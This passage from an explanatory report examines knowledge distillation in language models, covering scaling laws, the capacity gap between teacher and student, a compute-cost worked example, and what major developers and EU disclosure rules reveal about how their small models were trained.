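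With a teacher this large, most of the computation goes into running it. By the same estimate as before, training Maverick takes about 102 billion operations per token, and running Behemoth takes 576 billion. But Behemoth has to predict every token of its own training text while training anyway. Meta appears to have reused these predictions as targets for Maverick on most of the data, though its account is brief. It ran Behemoth separately only for text it added to Maverick's training.

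A teacher that is still being trained makes poor predictions at first. This may be why Meta's loss function changes the balance between the teacher's probabilities (soft targets) and the actual next token (hard targets) during training. Meta gives no formula, but the simplest version is the usual mixed loss, with the coefficient α on the soft-target term changing over time.

In the tea example, where the next word is "mug", an α of 0.2 gives a target of 0.86 for "mug" and 0.12 for "cup". With an α of 0.8, the targets are 0.44 and 0.48. The documentation for MaxText, a library for training language models, describes two ways to move α from a starting value to a final one, along a straight line or a cosine curve. Meta may have used a different method, such as a weight that depends on the teacher's certainty.

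Meta says co-distillation substantially improved quality but publishes no comparison with a Maverick trained without a teacher. It also credits Behemoth for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, though it describes co-distillation only for Maverick.

Meta never released Behemoth, so outsiders can download Maverick but can't compare it with its teacher. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025 while it was still training. In May, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that Meta had pushed its release back to the autumn or later. Analytics India Magazine reported that teams stopped testing it after Meta announced its superintelligence lab that summer. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public information about the family, still lists Behemoth as only previewed, and a researcher's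 notes titled *Llama 4* say Meta abandoned it because of poor performance. Meta's next model was Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* describes as closed, unlike the Llama models.

### Restrictions and shared weights

The table assumes that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities wherever there is a teacher.

| Starting weights | Tokenizer | Architecture | Release of the small model | Cost of running the teacher | Weights shared with the larger model |
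|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Normally the teacher's | Free choice | After a full training run | High, because the run is long | None |
| Cut from the larger model | Inherited | A reduced version of the larger model's | After the larger model and a repair run | Lower if the repair run is short | Inherited, then changed by training |
| Nested | Identical | A part of the larger model's | Together with the larger model, or later | None, unless the developer adds distillation | The same weights |
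| Separate, trained together | Normally the teacher's | Free choice | Possible before the teacher is finished | Mostly covered by the teacher's own training | None, unless the developer copies some first |

A family can fall into more than one row. The small Llama 3.2 models inherited weights from their 8-billion-parameter teacher but not from the 70-billion-parameter one. Ministral's weights came from its pre-training teacher, but Mistral used Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher in supervised fine-tuning, and the report describes no shared weights between Medium 3 and Ministral. Meta does not say how it set Maverick's starting weights. Maverick is not a simple slice of its teacher, Behemoth, because it has 128 experts (alternative feed-forward blocks, of which the model uses only some for each token) and Behemoth has 16.

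Shared weights can also be hard for outsiders to recognise. Mistral's rotation mixes the entries of the hidden list, so comparing the weights of a Ministral model and Mistral Small number by number would show little resemblance, even though the Ministral model began as a piece of Mistral Small.

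## How much ability carries over, and at what cost?

A developer can measure how much a teacher helps by training the same student twice, once with the teacher and once without, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 2. But running the teacher takes computation that the developer could have used to train the student longer, so a fair comparison has to include that computation.

### A scaling law for distillation

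A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for distillation during pre-training. The teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and training used up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's next-token distribution, at a temperature of 1. Mixing in the ordinary next-token loss in the best proportion gave statistically similar results.

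In one set of runs, Busbridge and colleagues used six teachers to train students of many sizes. Each teacher had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger teachers had also seen more text, and these runs alone could not separate the effect of a teacher's size from that of its training data. In another set, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers, making some small with long training and others large with short training. The teacher's size and training data affected the students only through the teacher's loss on real text. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, so a developer can save money by running the smaller one.

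For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens without a teacher, the predicted loss is

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the model and its training data grow. For a student with N_S parameters, trained on D_S tokens by a teacher with loss L_T, the formula becomes

L_S = L_T + M · (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′

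M = (1/L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or more text reduces the penalty. A better teacher has a lower L_T, but this also raises *M*, which increases the penalty. The invented figures below show how one student might perform with three different teachers.

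| Teacher's loss | Penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 2.30 | 0.25 | 2.55 |
| 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

The best of these teachers is not the best one for this student.

The fitted law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. That is accurate for a scaling law but imprecise for deciding whether to distill. At a loss of 2.8, a 1% error is 0.028, almost half of the 0.06 reduction in loss that Anshumann and colleagues' 300-million-parameter student gained from its teacher's full distribution. The formula also cannot predict that a student will beat its teacher, because the penalty is always positive, but some students in the experiments did.

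### When the teacher is worth its cost

If the teacher's computation isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training on a limited amount of text. With enough text or computation, ordinary training catches up and then overtakes it, though this happens later for larger students. The noise in ordinary next-token training averages out over a long run, but a distilled student is trained on the same teacher mistakes however long the run lasts.

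If the developer also has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, Busbridge and colleagues predict that, at any total budget, using the whole budget to train the student directly gives a lower loss than distillation. They point out that the opposite result would be strange, since it would mean that a student could fit the text better by learning from another model than by training on the text itself.

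A company that sells a family of models already trains the large model to sell it, so using it as a teacher adds only the cost of running it over the training text. Several small models can share that cost if they are trained on the same teacher predictions. Distillation can therefore be a good investment for such a company even when it would be a bad one for a company that would have to train a large model just to get one small model.

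The large model that a developer sells is still unlikely to be the ideal teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues count the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Beyond that size, it is better to train the teacher for longer than to make it bigger, because a bigger teacher also uses more compute on every token of the student's training.

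Developers have reason to be cautious about applying these recommendations at frontier scale. The recommendations extend to budgets of 10²⁵ operations, but even training a 12.6-billion-parameter model on all 512 billion tokens would have taken only about 4 × 10²².

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. The student has 10 billion parameters, the teacher uses 100 billion for each token, and the training text is 10 trillion tokens long.

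Training the student takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations. Running the teacher over the text once takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and running the teacher accounts for 77% of it. If the teacher was also trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took another 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

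The table gives the compute per student in units of 10²⁴ operations. The last column shows how much text the student could train on without a teacher using the same total compute. In the rows with four students, all four are the same size and share one saved set of teacher outputs.

| What the developer counts | Student's training | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training | Total | Text without a teacher |
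|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 trillion tokens |
| Teacher's outputs, one student | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.6 | 43 trillion |
| Teacher's outputs, four students | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 18 trillion |
| Everything, one student | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 143 trillion |
| Everything, four students | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 43 trillion |

Saving the teacher's outputs and reusing them for four students cuts the compute per student by more than half. With ten students, it would fall to 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third more than training without a teacher. The saved outputs are also useful if a run fails or the developer wants to try a different student design. Storing 12 randomly drawn tokens per position takes 360 terabytes, which is cheap for a company that trains models of this size.

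It is uncertain whether a distilled student would beat one trained on 43 trillion tokens without a teacher, because both runs are far outside the range over which the law was fitted. But 43 trillion tokens is more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. A developer that runs short of good text can use its spare computation to train on more tokens only by repeating text or generating some. Distillation may then be the better choice, even if ordinary training would produce a better model with unlimited text.

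### Later work on scaling

The law covers only pre-training on text that already exists. Song and Zheng point out that in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns, so the developer can't save the teacher's outputs in advance. Alibaba's tenfold saving over reinforcement learning for Qwen3 therefore isn't evidence for or against the law.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for comparable regularities in on-policy training. It measures how much ability a student gains and how fast, with teachers and students of different sizes, and tests whether a fit that leaves out one model size can predict the results for that size. It compares loss functions at equal KL divergence instead of equal computation, so it doesn't show which loss needs the least computation.

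One small student did little better with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) used on-policy distillation in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, to teach a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. With the larger teacher, the student's average accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 18.5% to 29.4% in the first 100 steps. The smaller teacher gave very similar results throughout training, and by the end its student solved 82.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Running the smaller teacher takes less than a third of the computation needed to run the larger one.

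The paper suggests that such a small student can't learn the finer distinctions in the larger teacher's predictions. The student also saw the teacher's probabilities for only 16 tokens at each position, which may have hidden some of those distinctions. The comparison covers one student and two mathematics benchmarks, so it does not show that a 4-billion-parameter teacher would be enough for other subjects.

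### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues observed the capacity gap in their experiments. As the teacher improved, the student's loss first fell and then rose. They argue that the cause is a difference in learning capacity, which includes both what a network can represent and how well training can find it, and that a difference in size is only a special case. A small teacher trained for a very long time can therefore also be too strong for its student.

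Other papers propose more specific causes. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a very strong teacher's predictions are often uncertain (high in entropy) or depend on reasoning too subtle for a small student. The explanation based on subtle reasoning fits the finding that small students learn less from long reasoning traces. High entropy is a less convincing cause in pre-training, because the average entropy of a well-calibrated model's predictions equals its loss on real text, so a better teacher should be less uncertain.

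According to *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the real obstacle is incompatible internal representations. The teacher encodes relations between categories in a form the student can neither represent nor easily learn, so the developer should adapt that knowledge to the student instead of forcing a closer match. This explanation could overlap with the learning capacity explanation, because a student with more capacity could represent more of the teacher's structure.

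These explanations lead to different remedies. If the teacher is too far ahead, the developer can use a teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. The developer can also use progressive distillation, in which the student starts with a weaker teacher and moves to stronger ones as it improves. If the representations don't match, a series of teachers may not help unless each one also encodes information more like the student does.

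Some experiments do not reach the point where a better teacher harms the student. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a report on models that analyse satellite observations of the Earth, compared three teachers for a student of fixed size.

| Teacher's parameters | Student's score |
|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.563 |
| 1 billion | 0.584 |
| 2 billion | 0.593 |

Each larger teacher produced a better student, but the second doubling brought less than half the gain of the first. The law for language models has a similar shape. With a better teacher, a student may improve, stay about the same, as in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, or get worse, depending on how far ahead of the student the teacher already is, so comparing only two teachers cannot show how strong the best teacher would be.

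Researchers also disagree about how much the gap matters in practice for students trained on reasoning traces. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual evaluations reflect how people would deploy such students. It also warns against applying theories about probability matching to this training, in which the student sees one written answer instead of a distribution. Differences in reasoning style can create a mismatch even between models of similar size.

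A developer choosing a teacher within its own model family has good reason to try more than one. When Mistral did this for Ministral 3, the stronger candidate was the worse pre-training teacher.

### Accuracy without close imitation

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and accuracy is how often the student is right. The two can differ widely. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its student answers 78. The student has kept 97.5% of the teacher's score, but there may be as few as 58 questions that both models answered correctly.

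Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that student image classifiers often improved without matching their teachers closely, and that a closer match did not always make them more accurate. Busbridge and colleagues found something similar in language models. Each improvement in the teacher increased the KL divergence between teacher and student, but the student still became better at predicting real text, up to the best teacher for that student.

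*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes conditions in which a student imitates its teacher more and more closely without getting better at the task. If the teacher makes systematic mistakes, the student can imitate it more closely by copying them.

A high benchmark score is poor evidence that a student model has inherited some other property of its teacher, and imitating the teacher closely does not guarantee a high score. A developer that cares about a particular behaviour has to test the student for it.

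Training for longer may improve both fidelity and accuracy, though the evidence is mixed. Beyer and colleagues argued in 2022 that a good teacher is "patient and consistent", because their image classifiers kept benefiting from a teacher over very long training runs, as long as teacher and student saw the same version of each image. This appears to conflict with the scaling law, in which ordinary training eventually does better than distillation. A likely reason is that image classifiers go through the same labelled images many times, while most of the language models behind the scaling law saw each piece of text only once. With repetition, a classifier trained the ordinary way starts to memorise the labels, but a teacher's predictions for each newly cropped or altered image still contain new information.

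### What the scores of current siblings show

Anthropic published scores for Haiku 5.5 next to those of Sonnet 5.5. The table uses these scores as reproduced in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) and adds Haiku's score as a share of Sonnet's. The knowledge-work scores are ratings instead of percentages, so a share would mean little.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 as a share of Sonnet 5.5 |
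|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (knowledge work) | 735 | 1620 | 1840 | |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 614 | 1578 | 1824 | |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 15.7% | 72.4% | 83.9% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 10.2% | 45.9% | 56.9% | 81% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 18.7% | 57.4% | 64.5% | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 0.0% | 39.2% | 70.6% | 56% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | Not reported | 46.4% | 52.1% | 89% |
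| Chartography (visual reasoning) | 6.4% | 46.4% | 61.6% | 75% |

Sonnet scores higher than Haiku in every row, but the margins vary widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, tools reduce Haiku's deficit from 11.0 to 7.1 points, perhaps because the model can use them to look up missing facts. Haiku does worst on Terminal-Bench, which consists of long professional tasks with many steps.

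Small differences in accuracy per step compound over a long task. If a task had 20 independent steps and one mistake ruined it, a model would need to get 98.3% of steps right to reach Sonnet's score and 95.4% to reach Haiku's. A 31-point gap could therefore come from a difference of about three points per step. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions exactly, and models can often correct their mistakes, but the same effect makes a small model look much weaker on long tasks than on short ones.

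A smaller model can beat an older, larger one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Sonnet 5, the previous Sonnet, scored 10.3%. Within the current generation, Sonnet 5.5 scores within two points of the more expensive Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are product tiers, and the gap in ability between them depends on the task and changes with each release.

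The score gap between two sibling models reflects everything that differs between them, which may include training data, training time, post-training and the effort settings used in the benchmark runs. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 came out within 15 days of each other, but we can't tell from release dates when Anthropic trained them or which improvements reached which model. On OSWorld, Haiku gained 56.7 points from one version to the next, while only 11.5 points separate the new version from Sonnet. We can't tell from the scores whether a teacher model contributed to Haiku's gain.

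Estimating the effect of distillation requires a third score, that of the same small model trained without a teacher. It is then possible to calculate how much of the gap the teacher closed:

share of gap closed = (distilled student − ordinary student) / (teacher − ordinary student)

In the speech recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, distillation closed 1.9 points of the 2.2-point gap between the ordinary student and its teacher, or 86%. The same calculation can't be done for Haiku because we don't have the score it would have reached without distillation. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet was its teacher. The published Terminal-Bench scores would fit distillation closing 23% of the gap, if Haiku would have scored 30% without it, or none of the gap, if Haiku would have scored 39.2% anyway.

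## What have the frontier developers said about their own small models?

A developer knows whether its small model was distilled from a larger one, which can't be determined from benchmark scores. Google has confirmed distillation for several of its small models, and Anthropic has denied that a larger model helped to train one of its small models. Much of what developers publish is less clear, because phrases such as "based on" or "synthetic data" could describe distillation or something else.

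### Google on Gemini 1.5 and 2.5

Google launched Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024. In *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, Demis Hassabis (2024), the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote that the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro had trained it "through a process called 'distillation'". He credited this process for Flash's skill at summarising, captioning and extracting data from long documents. His post is stronger evidence that Flash was distilled than that distillation produced these skills, because he didn't compare Flash with a version trained without a teacher.

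Hassabis names both the teacher and the student, but he describes the process only as a transfer of the most essential knowledge and skills. That description would fit training the student on the teacher's probabilities, on its text, or on its scores for the student's own attempts. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 calls the process online distillation. The term usually means that the teacher runs while the student trains, and the teacher may still be learning too.

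In its report on Gemini 2.5 a year later, Google confirmed that models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as the 1.5 series had. It also identified the training signal as the teacher's next-token distribution, which it saves in a "k-sparse" form with only *k* entries per position. Google estimates that this still multiplies the storage and flow of training data by *k*, but gives no value for *k*. If *k* were 64, the 40 terabytes of text in the earlier storage example would become about 2.6 petabytes. Google considers the extra data worthwhile because distillation brings a "significant quality improvement" to its smaller models.

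Because Google saves the predictions in advance, this part of the training must be off-policy. Google's description leaves out which model was the teacher and how Google chose the *k* entries. The method of choosing entries matters because keeping only the most likely tokens can bias the student.

The statement mentions the 1.5 and 2.5 series but not Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Google presents in the same report. Google probably did not drop distillation for one generation and then resume it, but that is an inference.

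### What "based on" means in the Gemini 3 cards

Google's documents on the next generation are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) never mentions distillation. The sentence "Gemini 3 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro" appears under "Model dependencies", architecture and training dataset. For further details on the last two, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

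This sentence could mean that Flash is a smaller network of the same design as Pro, that it was trained on the same data, that it reuses some of Pro's weights through pruning or nesting, or that it was trained on Pro's outputs. It appears under architecture and training data, which suggests that the two models share at least some of their design and data. Distillation is also a reasonable guess because Google used it for Flash models in the 1.5 and 2.5 series, but the card does not confirm it.

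Google also uses the phrase when no larger model is involved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3 Flash as the model's basis, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) each name the previous Flash model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) follows the same pattern.

| Model | Date of card | "Based on" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
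| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

A new version of a model is often the old one with further training, so Google's phrase seems to mean only that one model was derived from another in some way. It doesn't confirm that Gemini 3 Flash was distilled.

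The 3.5 Flash card also contains scores that distillation from a larger model could not easily explain alone. Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most generally capable model, by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and by 57.9% to 43.0% on a test of financial analysis. It scored lower than 3.1 Pro on abstract puzzles and on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam (40.2% against 44.4%). If 3.1 Pro was a teacher, Flash must have learned some of its skill at long practical tasks elsewhere, perhaps through reinforcement learning or from an unreleased Google model.

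Google launched the first of its cheaper Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen, on 12 November 2026. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes it as a fast, cost-efficient model for agents and everyday tasks. Neon followed six days later, and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* promises frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. DualMedia, a web agency in Paris, calls Hydrogen an adaptation of Gemini 4 Carbon. It cites Google DeepMind's data sheet for how much text Hydrogen can process, but gives no source for this description. The agency may have paraphrased a statement that Hydrogen is "based on" Carbon.

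### A distillation service for Google's customers

Google also lets some customers distil its models for their own use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* describes a tool in which Gemini 3.1 Pro is the teacher and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the student. The customer uploads prompts without answers. The teacher writes one to five answers to each prompt, four by default, and the service fine-tunes the student on them.

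The student trains on the teacher's final answers and its "raw thoughts", meaning its reasoning traces, which developers try hardest to keep from outsiders. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. A diagram shows the student learning from "distributions", but the written explanation mentions only answers and thoughts.

Google Cloud recommends at least 1,000 prompts for its distillation service and accepts up to 50,000. With four answers per prompt, each as long as the examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, 50,000 prompts would produce about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used. The service handles only text and cuts off the teacher's output after 24,000 tokens, which could remove the end of a long solution.

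A single request generates the teacher's answers and trains the student on them. A customer who wants to train again on the same prompts has to pay for new answers, while a developer working on its own models can save the answers and reuse them. Combining the steps probably also helps Google keep the raw thoughts from the customer.

In its documentation, Google Cloud recommends the service for tasks on which the teacher is much better than the student, because distillation can then transfer more. That advice is sensible as long as the student can learn the teacher's reasoning, which small students sometimes can't. Google Cloud also tells customers to compare the finished student with both the original Flash and the teacher, on prompts outside the training data.

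According to the documentation, the service is in early access. Customers must apply through a sales representative, and Google initially grants access for 30 days. It is hard to tell from this how many customers have used it or whether Google plans a general release.

The service shows that Google has a working system for training a Flash model on a Pro model's reasoning. It is not evidence of how Google originally made Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the teacher, 3.1 Pro, is newer than the student. In the index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the card for 2.5 Flash dates from September 2025 at the latest and the one for 3.1 Pro from February 2026.

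### OpenAI

GPT-5.6 Luna was OpenAI's small model in the summer of 2026, before GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers Luna and the larger Sol, and gives one account of training for both. The account lists public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The rest of it describes filtering, and it doesn't mention distillation or model-generated data.

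The account begins with "Like OpenAI's other models", so it is probably standard text that OpenAI did not write specifically for Luna.

A list of data sources is also unlikely to show whether a model had a teacher. If OpenAI had run Sol over public web pages and trained Luna to match Sol's probabilities, all the text would still have come from public web pages, and the list would be accurate. In on-policy distillation, Luna would write the text and Sol would only score it, so Sol would not be the source of any text either. Only training on Sol's written answers would add a source that is missing from the list. Even then, OpenAI introduces the list with "including", so it may be incomplete.

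OpenAI reports that Luna beat an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on all four of the company's health tests "despite its smaller size". Luna scored 53.3 to Sol's 55.0 on the general test, HealthBench, and 44.1 to Sol's 54.0 on the version for clinicians. These scores can't show whether Luna was distilled from another model.

The card also shows why a statement about a small model needs a date as well as a name. OpenAI released Sol and Luna in July, then put new versions with the same names into ChatGPT in August while keeping the July versions in its coding and office products. An account of how OpenAI trained one version of Luna may not apply to the other.

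Like Google, OpenAI has offered distillation to customers. In October 2024 it introduced tools for saving the answers of a large model such as GPT-4o and fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on them. It has also distilled models for research, in its November 2026 comparison of student models trained on exact reasoning traces and on summaries. Both cases show that OpenAI can distil its own models, but not that it made GPT-4o mini or Luna that way.

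### Anthropic and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet rumour

By January 2025, a rumour had spread that Claude 3.5 Sonnet owed its ability to Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic had not released. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, remembers it as a claim that Sonnet was a distilled version of Opus. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, gives a different version, that Anthropic had used synthetic data from unreleased models such as Opus.

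Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the rumour that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive ...".

The words "in any way" make the denial broad. They rule out both forms of the rumour, as well as using a larger model to score Sonnet's attempts or choose the better of two answers, whether or not that counts as distillation. Taken literally, the sentence also excludes Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude model on sale at the time. It does not exclude a teacher of Sonnet's size or smaller, so Anthropic could still have used synthetic data from an earlier Sonnet.

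Amodei made the statement to support an argument about cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train its V3 model, and many commentators compared this with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei replied that Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's" to train. If Sonnet had learned from an expensive unreleased model, that figure would have left out most of the cost.

Amodei therefore had an interest in denying the rumour, and outsiders can't check the denial. But he didn't need such a broad statement about a particular model to make his argument about cost, and a false one would have been risky because so many employees knew the truth. The denial is much better evidence than the rumour, for which neither Willison nor The Decoder gives a source.

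It is less clear which version of Sonnet the denial covers. Amodei places the model's release 15 months after GPT-4's, in June 2024, and its training 9 to 12 months before the essay, which Willison calculates as roughly January to April 2024. The dates surprised Willison because Sonnet's self-reported training cutoff was April 2024, and he expected the data to end when training began. In October 2024, Anthropic released an improved model also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei does not mention separately. His denial may cover both versions, but his dates fit only the first.

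The denial is also limited to one mid-sized model. It does not concern Haiku, and Anthropic has trained several generations of models since.

### "Synthetic data generated by other models"

Anthropic mentions generated data in describing its small models but doesn't say where that data came from. According to InfoQ (2025), the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 included public internet text, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated internally. The internally generated data could be text written by a larger Claude model, by Haiku itself or by Anthropic's staff.

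The descriptions from 2026 are slightly more specific. Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a website about its models and safety practices. This confirms that Haiku 5.5 learned partly from text that another model wrote. Readers might take the phrase as a discreet admission that Opus or Sonnet taught Haiku.

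But Anthropic uses the same phrase for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and also used it in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which rank above the Opus line. If the phrase meant that a model was distilled from a larger sibling, Anthropic would have needed a still larger model for Fable and Mythos. It could have an unreleased one, but a simpler explanation is that the company uses synthetic data for all its models and describes it in standard wording.

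The "other models" could be larger, smaller or older than the one being trained, and they may not be Anthropic's own. Their text may not have been answers for the student to imitate, so training on it may not count as distillation. As with OpenAI's list, the phrase would not reveal a teacher that supplied only probabilities or scores.

For Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic gives synthetic data as an example of "other sources", while for Opus it is the last item on the list. This difference in wording is too slight to suggest that the small models had a different kind of training.

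Anthropic says Haiku 5.5 was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then underwent substantial post-training. It describes the training of Sonnet and Opus in nearly the same words. Either stage could have involved a teacher model, but Anthropic does not say in these descriptions whether a larger Claude model taught Haiku 5.5.

Google's model cards have a field for naming a parent model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026), which EU rules require, lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies, but Opus is not one of the company's small models.

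### Statements about the industry as a whole

Developers have spoken more openly about distillation in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes that frontier developers "may use or authorize distillation in select cases". Its first example is making smaller, more efficient versions of their flagship models. It calls this authorised distillation, a term that covers any distillation within a company and distillation from open models whose licences allow it.

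Under the Forum's broad definition, the student may learn from the teacher's inputs and outputs or from its inner activations, which are the numbers passed between the network's layers. The statement names no developer or model, and its use of "may" leaves open how often any developer does this.

In a blog post quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic says that frontier labs "routinely" distil their own models for customers. This is hard to reconcile with the Forum's phrase "in select cases". Both texts are mainly about adversarial distillation and mention the legitimate kind to make clear that Anthropic and the Forum don't object to the technique, so neither is a careful survey of industry practice. Anthropic is a frontier lab and presumably knows its own practices, so at least some Claude models probably had a larger Claude as a teacher, though the post doesn't identify them.

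Companies that let anyone download their models have usually said more. Meta named Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher of Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral published its procedure for pruning and distilling Ministral 3, and Alibaba described both phases of distillation for the small Qwen3 models. Researchers and customers who build on downloaded weights have more use for such details, and the developer has already given up some secrecy by releasing the weights. Google's report on Gemma 4, however, doesn't mention distillation.

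### How the statements compare

The table grades what each developer has voluntarily said about particular models. "Method described" means the developer said what the student learned from, even if it didn't name the teacher or give the formula. "Synthetic data only" means the developer mentions text from other models but no teacher.

A developer's silence about whether it distilled a small model is not evidence either way, because a developer that did may want to keep its method secret, and one that didn't has little reason to say so.

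| Developer | Small model | Grade | What the developer has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Gemma 3 | Method described | The student learns from the teacher's next-token distribution |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | Method described | The same, with *k* entries saved per position; teacher not named |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Distillation confirmed without method | Gemini 1.5 Pro was the teacher |
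| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Silent | "Based on" Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Silent | "Based on" Gemini 3 Flash |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Silent | Training similar to Gemma 3's, with no mention of distillation |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | Silent | One list of data sources for Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Denied for a named model | No larger or more expensive model was involved |
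| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Synthetic data only | The same phrase as for Opus 5.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Method described | Co-distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 | Method described | Pruning, then distillation from Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, six smaller models | Method described | Teacher's text first, then on-policy distillation |

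## What do required disclosures and outside evidence add?

Developers choose what to write in blog posts and model cards, but the European Union requires them to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose AI model. The official form has a field that covers distillation. A full answer there would often identify a small model's teacher, but many answers so far are too broad to do that.

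### What developers have to disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required these summaries since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must publish the summary by the day it puts a model on the EU market, even if the model is free and open source. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, the deadline is August 2027. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rule, gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

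The form is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under "model dependencies", the developer names any model already on the EU market that it modified to make the new one, for example by fine-tuning. A pruned model probably counts as a modification of the model it came from. But a student that starts from random weights is not a modified version of its teacher, so the developer can truthfully leave the teacher out of this field.

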